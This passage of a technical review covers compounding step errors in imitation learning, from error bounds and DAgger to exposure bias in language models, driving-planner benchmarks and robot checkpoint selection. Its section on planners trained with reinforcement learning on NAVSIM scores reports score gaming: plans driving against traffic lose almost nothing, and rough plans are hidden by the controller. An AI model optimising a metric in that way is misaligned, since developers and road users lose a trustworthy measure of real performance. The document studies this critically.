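The second experiment also varied the state of the environment. It used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers stopped each run when the agent first changed the apps' data. They then either kept or undid the change, and showed the next model a message reporting either success or failure. The table gives the share of whole tasks that the same two models completed.

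| Message in the record | Change missing from the apps | Change present in the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true, even when it reported that the action had failed. After a false report of success, they often left the change undone. A false report of failure could make a model do the same thing twice. In tasks where the change added an entry to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may account for part of the difference. In a wider test, six of eight models clearly benefited more from a success message when the change was present than when it was missing.

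These experiments do not show how often an agent's record differs from the world in practice, because the researchers chose the cases. But of the 1,074 original grid-filling runs that agents declared finished, 393 ended with a wrong value in the grid that the agent's own record showed it had entered.

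## What theory guarantees when a small step error is repeated

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation have worked out how much damage a small step error can do over a whole task. Most of their results concern behaviour cloning, but they also apply to language models because teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) explains that each action is a token and each state is the text so far.

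### The eT² bound

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every second a car is off the road. On the states in the expert's own runs, the learner picks a different action from the expert a fraction e of the time, so e is its teacher-forced error rate. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost in its own rollouts can grow with the square of the horizon. The bound is

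J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + eT²,

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

The derivation is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner acts as the expert would, so it visits the same states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, its error rate at that step on the expert's states. These rates average e over the T steps, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most their sum, eT. In the worst case, every remaining step then costs 1. A mistake therefore adds at most T, and the expected extra cost is at most eT × T.

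With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound is 100. That is also the highest possible cost of a 100-step run, so the bound guarantees nothing at 99% accuracy. At 99.9% accuracy the bound falls to 10, but for a 1,000-step task it is 1,000, again the highest possible cost. The bound is informative only when e is below 1/T.

Some learners reach this worst-case bound. Suppose a 100-step road forks at the first step, with no way back, and each step on the wrong branch has a cost of 1. A learner that always takes the wrong branch, but would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99 steps, has an error rate of 1% and a total cost of 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example from the earlier paper with a total cost of (1 − eT)J(expert) + eT². This is the cost of a learner that incurs the full T with probability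 eT and otherwise incurs the same cost as the expert.

Errors spread evenly over a run do less harm, but still far more than the step score would lead one to expect. Suppose the right output is always the same binary digit as the one before, and a model copies the previous digit but flips it 1% of the time. When it receives the correct previous digit, it makes one mistake per 100 steps on average. When it copies its own output, each flip leaves it wrong until the next flip. For T steps and a flip rate of e, the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2, which Ross and colleagues quote from a 2006 result by Kääriäinen. For 100 steps at the 1% rate, this is about 28.7 mistakes.

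### Labelling the states the learner visits

The recording of the bread errand does not show what the robot should do when it is in the post office without bread. *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets this missing information from the expert. Ross and colleagues first train a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, on the expert's own runs. They then let the learner act, and the expert states what it would have done in every state the learner reached. They add these labelled states to the earlier data and train the next policy on all of it. After many rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. In early rounds the expert can also take some actions itself,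 because a poor first policy may reach states that a better one would never visit.

The guarantee for this kind of training uses an error rate measured on the learner's own states. If e now denotes that rate, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most ueT. To prove this, we start with a run in which the expert takes every step, then give the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner takes them all. Each handover changes who chooses one action, which raises the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and then by at most u. Adding up all T handovers gives ueT.

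If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra task loss is of order eT. With T = 100, e = 0.01 and u = 3, the bound is 3 instead of 100. On the forked road, no expert can undo the wrong turn, so u is as large as T and the bound is eT² again, even with better training data.

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy with a bound of this form, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex training loss. The error rate in the bound is that of the best single policy the model can represent, measured on all the states collected. If the model can't copy the expert in those states, that rate is high and the guarantee is weak.

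DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. The expert was a person in the first game and a planning program in the second. A program can easily label thousands of unusual states, but a person has to judge situations they would never have got into.

### A guarantee that does not worsen with the horizon

For years, the eT² bound suggested that behaviour cloning needed far more data than interactive methods on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this need not be true if training minimises the *log loss*, as language model training already does. At each step, the log loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives to the expert's action.

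For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the expected reward that the learner loses relative to the expert is at most

8R ln(2N/δ)/n.

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of expert runs in the training data. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and does not include the horizon. For example, if success earns a reward of 1, the model can represent a million policies and δ is 1%, then 3,100 demonstrations are enough to keep the model's success rate within 5 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000.

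The result depends on several conditions, and the horizon can come back when one of them fails.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The model can represent the expert's policy exactly | Errors can grow with the horizon |
| The total reward has a fixed cap, such as 1 for success | If every step can earn up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to T |
| The range of possible policies does not grow with T, as when the model uses the same weights at every step | A separate policy for each step adds another factor of T |
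| The expert always takes the same action in the same state | The bound shrinks with √n instead of n, although a fixed reward cap still keeps it free of T |

If the expert chooses actions with some randomness and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest log loss.

The proof treats each demonstration as one example of a complete run. It can do this because the log losses at each step add up to the log loss of the whole action sequence, so training picks the policy under which the recorded runs are most likely. The proof can then bound the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same in the learner's runs as in the expert's because, as with exact match, the two are identical up to the first disagreement. A run with a disagreement loses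 at most R, however long it is.

### Why a low average error is not enough

An average 0/1 error, which counts each step as right or wrong, gives no such control over whole runs, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in a run can still be as high as eT. Foster and colleagues point out that although a 1,000-step run contains more data than a 10-step run, its steps depend on one another, so the guaranteed average error does not fall. Turning that average into a guarantee about rollouts then multiplies the bound by T.

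A published log loss per token has the same weakness, because it is also an average that must be multiplied by the sequence length. The horizon-free guarantee comes from the training method, the amount of data and the conditions above, so it can't be inferred from a step score.

The guarantee can also hold but be too loose to be useful. On path-star graphs, GPT-2 large fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones. If each of its roughly 774 million weights takes 16 bits, ln N is about 8.6 billion, and the formula gives an upper bound of roughly 343,000 on the loss in success rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. More refined ways of measuring the range of policies can give much smaller bounds.

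Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks whose length they could change. They trained one network as the expert and had a second network of the same design imitate it from random starting weights, which ensured that the learner could represent the expert. In Walker2d, where a stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not noticeably increase the learner's relative loss of reward. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. The researchers attribute this to the more complex policy the expert needed for longer strings. A longer task can therefore be harder to learn even if errors do not compound.

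Under the conditions for the deterministic guarantee, with rewards at every step, no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning on all problems, but DAgger can still do much better on particular ones. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert about its own mistakes has to learn only the correction, whereas a learner with only recordings has to master the first action.

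### When the model cannot represent the expert

In practice a model often can't copy its expert exactly. It may be smaller than the model it imitates, or it may lack information the expert had. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what next-token training does in this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compared the model that training produces with the best one it could have produced.

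A model with a lower average step error can still make mistakes in more tasks. In a hypothetical case with 500-step tasks, Model A completes 999 of every 1,000 tasks perfectly and gets every step wrong in the remaining one, so its average step error is 0.1%. Model B has a step error of 0.09%, spread independently over all tasks. Model B scores better under a training objective that adds up step errors, but it makes a mistake in about 36% of tasks, compared with 0.1% for Model A.

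Rohatgi and colleagues measured the gap between a model and the expert with the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole sequences of T steps. This distance is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the best available model is at distance d from the expert, training with the log loss can return one at a distance of order dT, up to a constant limit. In the worst case the ordinary log loss does even worse, because a model that gives zero probability to something in the data receives an infinite penalty. The researchers fixed this with a modified loss, which needs the expert's probabilities at each step and whose guarantee still includes a factor of roughly T. They also proved that no training objective that sums losses over steps, including those that interactive methods use, can avoid a factor of order T in general.

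The recorded runs contain enough information to avoid this growth. A known statistical method keeps the factor constant, but it needs a kind of optimisation that is impractical for large models. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better than a factor of T, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. With only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, but this takes more computation.

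### When actions are continuous

The bounds so far treat each action as either right or wrong. A learner that turns a steering wheel by 3.01 degrees whenever the expert turns it by 3.00 would count as wrong at every step, so e would be 1 and the bounds would guarantee nothing. For such actions, the size of the error matters, and so does whether the system shrinks or amplifies it over later steps. If errors shrink by 10% a step and the learner adds a new error of 0.001 at each step, the total never exceeds 0.01. If a single error of 0.001 grows by 10% a step, it reaches 13.8 after 100 steps.

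Small errors can compound even in an *exponentially stable* system, where the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast. Many machines seem safe for this reason. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. It proves that in some of them, any learner with a smooth, deterministic policy has an error when it acts that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error the best learning method could achieve on the expert's states.

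The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't determine from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well on the recorded states must destabilise one of the two systems, where its small errors grow exponentially. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, and still holds if the policy adds the same random noise in every state.

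Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways around it:

- With *action chunking*, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again.
- A *diffusion policy* generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, which lets its randomness vary with the state in complicated ways.
- Ordinary behaviour cloning is enough if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around its usual path and the expert's control stabilises the system.

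They simulated a system built to be hard in this way. Plain behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. But sending no control signal, or only random noise, produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system settles by itself. The remedies reduced the compounding, but imitation still didn't work well on this example.

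If the system may be unstable, the error grows exponentially under any policy or learning algorithm, unless the learner can interact with the expert or the system. Text generation avoids this particular problem because its tokens are discrete. EmbedPlan's accuracy showed a similar contrast between feeding back raw numerical predictions and replacing each one with the nearest real state.

### How much exposure bias harms generated text

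To protect language models from their own mistakes, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling* in 2015. It replaces some of the correct earlier words in the training input with words the model has generated, and does this more often as training goes on. Unlike DAgger, it has no expert to say what should follow the altered history, so the target is still the next word of the recording. If the robot had already gone to the post office, it would still learn "buy bread" as its next action.

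Such methods make sense if exposure bias does serious harm, but two groups who measured it came to different conclusions. Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for a perfect writer. At each token, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from this reference model's, both on real text and on text GPT-2 had written. The table shows how much larger the total error was on GPT-2's own text, and a score for repeated four-token sequences, which was 0.03 for human text.

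| How GPT-2 chose each token | Excess error | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token (greedy decoding) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from its probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with more randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |

The model's average error on real text is the same in every row, because the way it chooses tokens does not affect its predictions from a reference history. *Perplexity*, the standard score for language models, is calculated from that average. The logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the step error on real text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on generated text.

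Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic, but the excess was modest. At 61%, it made the total 1.61 times the error expected without accumulation, while the eT² bound would allow hundreds of times that error over a few hundred tokens. Some of the excess may also come from the choice of reference model. GPT-2 had no special training on Wikipedia, so the two models may have disagreed more simply because GPT-2's text drifted towards other styles.

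He, Zhang and colleagues found much less harm in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), published as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021). They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, gave it histories taken from real articles or written by the model itself, and scored the next 20 tokens. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, real histories improved the results by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow meaningfully as the history went from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters gave the continuations almost the same marks for quality. Real histories had an advantage of about 3% in consistency with the preceding text, some of which reflects the lower quality of the model-written histories.

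He and colleagues also shuffled the words of real histories. This lowered the quality score by up to about 10%, so the test could detect a harmful history. The gap shrank as the model kept writing after the shuffled words. The researchers call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it stops errors from building up. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its history would show no exposure bias on their measure, however badly it wrote.

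The two studies measured different things. He and colleagues mostly scored short, randomly sampled continuations after at most about 100 tokens of history. Arora and colleagues added up differences in probability over much longer texts, and found the largest excess when the model always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding tends to produce loops, in which a repeated sentence makes another repetition more likely. *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) also attributes the growth of such mistakes to a self-reinforcing mechanism. The decoding method can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Arora and colleagues still found a 39% excess with ordinary sampling.

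Removing exposure bias does not necessarily improve the output. He et al. tested ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, and found that it usually predicted better from text it had generated than from real text. But its creators acknowledged that it wrote worse text than a model trained in the standard way.

Neither group measured whether a model completed a task. A text generator recovers if its next sentences are good, even when they no longer follow from the opening. But a robot that leaves the bakery without bread can act sensibly for the rest of the run and still fail the errand, unless it goes back for the bread.

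## Self-driving planners: matching recorded drivers against driving

Driving researchers score planners in two ways that correspond to teacher forcing and rollout. In *open-loop evaluation*, the planner proposes a path from a moment in a recorded drive, and the next input comes from the recording regardless of that path. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the planner controls a car, nearly always a simulated one, so its steering affects its next input.

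The traditional open-loop measure is *displacement error*, the distance between the planner's predicted position and the human driver's recorded position at the same moment. Researchers average it over the whole plan or report it only for the last point. Under either method, one driver's path is the only fully correct answer, although nearby paths score better than distant ones.

Closed-loop scores measure how well the planner drives. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. Its closed-loop score starts with a weighted average of the safety margin to other road users (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The benchmark multiplies this average by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against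 the traffic or making no progress. A planner that gets 60% for progress and full marks for everything else scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 87.5%, but it scores zero if it leaves the road.

### A drift of ten centimetres a second

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving down the middle of a straight one-lane road 3.5 metres wide, with 85 centimetres to spare on each side. Every half-second, the planner plans a path for the next four seconds, and every path drifts left by 10 centimetres a second. At half-second intervals along each path, the planned positions are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 centimetres from the recorded ones, so the average displacement error is 22.5 centimetres. In open loop the error never grows, because each new plan starts from the car's recorded position in the middle of the road.

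In closed loop, each plan starts from wherever the previous plan took the car. If the car keeps drifting at the same rate, its left wheels leave the road after 8.5 seconds.

Suppose another planner draws the same path from the middle of the road but steers back when it is off-centre, at 20 centimetres a second for every metre of offset. At 50 centimetres from the centre, this correction cancels the drift, and the car stays on the road. The two planners have the same open-loop score because the human driver was never off-centre, so the recording doesn't test how a planner recovers.

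### Similar steering errors, different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA driving simulator, varying the amount of training data, the network design and the training method. The networks chose only the steering angle, while a program with full knowledge of the simulation controlled the speed. At several points in training, they measured each network's steering error on recorded drives and its success rate on 25 trips. The main results come from a town and weather conditions that were not in the training data.

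Among the half of the results with the lowest steering error, the correlation between squared error and success rate had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Leaving out the worst half usually weakens a correlation, so this figure shows how poorly the error distinguished among reasonably accurate networks. Of two networks with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

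Two changes to the test recordings made the error more informative. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances that the expert had to correct, and to 0.77 when they included images from cameras facing left and right. Both changes test the network on views that a driver on the normal path would not have, and the lane example lacks those views.

Changing the formula helped less. The correlation was 0.61 for absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than squared error does. Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up errors over successive steps to detect a steady drift, but this did not improve the correlation.

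### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

The disagreement was starker in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), which tested planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Each scenario is a 15-second simulation that starts from a real traffic situation. Other road users repeated their recorded movements in one closed-loop test, while in the second, other vehicles reacted to the planner's car. All scores are out of 100.

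| Planner | How it plans | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Closed loop, vehicles react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Fixed rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Urban Driver | Network trained on human driving | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Small network trained on human driving | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that simulate 15 possible paths and pick one | 42 | 93 | 92 |
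| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed plus a network that adjusts later positions | 84 | 93 | 92 |

IDM, a set of rules more than 20 years old, had the lowest open-loop score but drove much better than the two networks. In one scenario it chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so this lowered only its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop it extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road, much like the drifting car in the example.

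PDM-Hybrid does well on both measures, but it also shows that the two can have little to do with each other. The controller that steers the simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each plan, while the open-loop score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues kept the rule-based planner's first two seconds and trained a network to adjust only the later positions. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

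### Predicting the path from the car's own speed

Over a few seconds, most cars keep roughly the same speed and direction. A planner can therefore achieve a low displacement error by extrapolating the car's own motion, which researchers call its *ego status*. Zhiqi Li and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. A simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best planners of the time, without any information about the road, traffic lights or other vehicles.

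Dauner and colleagues found signs of the same problem on nuPlan. When they gave a version of PDM-Open without route information two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its two closed-loop scores fell from 50 to 34 and from 51 to 38. The car's past motion predicts well what a human driver will do next, but in closed loop that motion includes the planner's own mistakes.

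### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A planner that relies on the car's speed can also be unable to start moving once it has stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *inertia problem*. In recorded drives, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so a network trained on these drives can learn not to accelerate at low speed instead of learning to respond to the traffic light.

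This mistake barely lowers a planner's score on an open-loop test. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, with ten images a second. A planner that never starts from a stop is wrong only on the last of the 300 images, when the driver presses the accelerator, so it gets 99.7% of them right. Once the recorded car is moving, the planner can use its speed to predict that it should keep going. In closed loop, no driver presses the accelerator for the planner, so the car never leaves the light. The decision to start moving, like the choice of the first node in a path-star route, determines the outcome but is too rare to affect average accuracy much.

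Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failure to inertia when the car had not tried to move for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of data. Most of their best results came from networks trained on only 10 hours. More hours of routine driving apparently strengthened the misleading pattern faster than they added useful variety.

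To reduce the problem, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encourages it to detect lights and open road. This raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in an unfamiliar town without traffic. In dense traffic, the rate rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still failed to restart. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network with a separate stage that learns when the car should stop or go. The added stage greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Other traffic also helped, because a vehicle moving off ahead could prompt the stationary car to follow.

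### What NAVSIM simulates

NAVSIM, a benchmark introduced in 2024, tests planners on recorded data but replaces displacement error with a short simulation. It takes a single four-second plan, and a standard controller steers a simple model of a car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original NAVSIM score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12.

NC penalises collisions the car causes, and DAC penalises leaving the road. TTC measures the safety margin before a possible collision, EP measures progress and C measures comfort.

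Unlike displacement error, this scoring can still give full marks to a plan that passes a parked van on a different line from the human's, and it takes at least half the marks from a plan that stays close to the human's path but clips a wall. It also makes the ego-status shortcut much less effective. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.664 for a network that uses only ego status, compared with 0.839 for TransFuser, an established planner that also uses the car's sensors.

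Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. They collected published results for 15 planners, but only eight had complete scores on both benchmarks. The *rank correlation* between the two scores, which is 1 when the planners are in the same order on both, was 0.90. The progress part of the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while the collision avoidance part had a rank correlation of only 0.45.

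By comparison, displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners. The correlation should be negative, because lower error is better, but one this weak could easily arise by chance with only seven planners. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from only eight planners, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Some of the eight are also much weaker than the others, which makes them easy to rank. Among the four with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation calculated from the same data is only 0.6. All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, so that measure could hardly distinguish between them, and its low correlation doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant.

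The two benchmarks ordered three of the 28 pairs of planners differently. Two of those pairs included SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank to caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. But they used Bench2Drive's own scoring rules, and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that these rules report speed separately and leave it out of the driving score. Caution might still have lowered SafeDrive's score in other ways, such as by getting it stuck. Chance could also have contributed, because the same planner's score can vary by about five points between runs, and SafeDrive was only seven points behind one of the planners that moved ahead of it.

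### Good plans for turns, failed turns

NAVSIM still tests a planner only at or near positions that a recorded driver reached. Its second version adds a test on images prepared in advance, which show views from near where the driver was four seconds later, but they don't show the result of the planner's own plan. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) investigated what this omits, using 269 junction turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets.

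Four released planners scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, where the recorded human drive scored 94.5. On NAVSIM's examples of turns, between 86% and 95% of their plans succeeded. When they had to drive through turns in the simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of them, depending on the planner and the simulator. In the failures, the cars usually left the road or hit something beside it, and only about a tenth were caused by collisions with other vehicles.

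The researchers measured how one planner's own driving affected its predictions. When the planner started from recorded positions inside junctions, its predicted position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of cases. When it started from positions it had reached itself, this happened in 12% of cases.

They also changed the car's heading by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, towards the planner's weaker side, which differed between planners. This made three planners fail 22 of the 88 turns they normally passed. In another test, they corrected each plan for the car's heading error before the controller carried it out. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 when they applied corrections of the same size in random directions. Small heading errors therefore caused many failures, although the experiments don't show why the planners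 corrected them too little.

Training on positions the planner reached itself helped, as the theory behind DAgger predicts. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Further training on recorded drives raised this to 51%. They then let the model drive, labelled the positions it reached with a path back to the human's line, and trained it on those labels, which raised the pass rate to 76%. This stage also added speed-control rules, but removing them did not noticeably change the pass rate. Removing the labels from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in the three simulators.

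Artificial mistakes were less useful. The researchers pushed the car off course at junctions and trained the model to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them. However, it did no better on turns where nobody pushed the car.

### Training a planner for the score

Developers now also train planners on benchmark scores, which can make the scores a less reliable measure of good driving. Zhu and colleagues compared planners trained by imitation with versions further trained with reinforcement learning, usually with the NAVSIM score as the reward.

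The original score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. To test the effect of this omission, the researchers made 42 pairs of plans that were almost identical except that one went the wrong way. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the average difference in score within each pair was about 0.00002. The omission can matter when planners are optimised. After reinforcement learning, both sizes of the ReCogDrive planner scored higher but followed the correct driving direction slightly less well.

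The simulation can also hide rough plans. For the smaller ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared. The score is based on the simulated car's motion, where the peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 because the controller smoothed out much of the increase.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the improvements persisted in closed loop by running the planners on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half-second for four seconds. They moved the car either with the controller or by *playback*, which places it exactly at its planned position. The table shows the average score before and after reinforcement learning.

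| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

After reinforcement learning, the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller. When the researchers made Qwen-Drive keep its first plan, switching between the controller and playback changed its score by only 0.005. The harm therefore appeared when it planned repeatedly from its own results. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans included a slowdown after the first half-second, but the next plan typically replaced that slowdown with a higher speed.

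The reversal shows that a higher score can depend on one particular way of carrying out the plans. Playback is less realistic than the controller because a real car can't follow every plan exactly, so the result doesn't establish that Qwen-Drive would drive worse on a real road after reinforcement learning. NoRD improved under both conditions and followed the correct driving direction more often, so optimising a planner for the score doesn't have to make its driving worse. But NoRD started from a much lower score, which left more room for real improvement.

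### Why researchers still use open-loop tests

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says open-loop tests need few resources and are reproducible, and recommends them as supporting evidence rather than final proof of driving quality. A closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours for each planner, and the results vary between runs. An open-loop test on recorded drives gives almost the same result every time and uses real camera images, real streets and real human behaviour.

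Open-loop error can also be a better guide to driving performance when the planners are similar. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, a self-driving car company, that found a regular mathematical relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures as models of one design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across designs. A developer deciding whether to train a model for longer may therefore learn more from open-loop error than a buyer comparing two unrelated planners.

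Closed-loop scores have faults too. On nuPlan, a replay of the recorded human drive scored 94 when the other traffic was also a replay but only 80 when the other vehicles reacted. The human driving was the same in both tests, but a replay can't respond when simulated traffic behaves differently from the recording. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether comfort checks still measure what their designers intended when another closed-loop benchmark adopts them. An overall score can also hide differences in driving style. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway roadworks, two planners had nearly the same closed-loop score, although one made more progress by driving aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions.

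A planner's results can also depend heavily on the simulator. Gao and colleagues found that five planners passed an average of 64% of turns on the benchmark their developers had used for training or reporting results, but only 36% on the other two benchmarks. When the researchers replaced one simulator's controller with a different type, their own planner passed half as many turns.

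## Robots: error on held-out demonstrations against success on the task

Researchers who train robot arms by behaviour cloning usually keep some demonstrations out of the training data and measure how well the model predicts the demonstrator's actions in them. This measure, called *validation loss*, is like an open-loop driving score in that it tests the model only in recorded situations. It is quick to calculate, whereas every trial on a real robot takes minutes and someone has to reset the scene by hand.

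### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

A training run produces many *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points, and a developer has to pick one to use. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), better known as robomimic, tested picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and picking the last one. Each checkpoint attempted its task 50 times in simulation. Both methods picked checkpoints with success rates 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than that of the best checkpoint. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) quotes this result as 50% to 100% worse "on the robot", but the original range is wider and comes from simulation.

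The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss still performed poorly when Mandlekar and colleagues set aside more of the demonstrations, 30%, for validation on two of their harder tasks. When a robot arm had to fit a square nut onto a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. When two arms had to pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The best checkpoint's score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of about 40 measurements, but chance could not produce gaps this large. Validation loss reached its lowest point within the first 300 of 2,000 passes through the data, and after that the loss and the success rate often rose together.

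In *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021), another study done in simulation, a lower test loss did not reliably mean more successes either, so the researchers chose checkpoints by running them on the task.

### Four policies and 930 real trials

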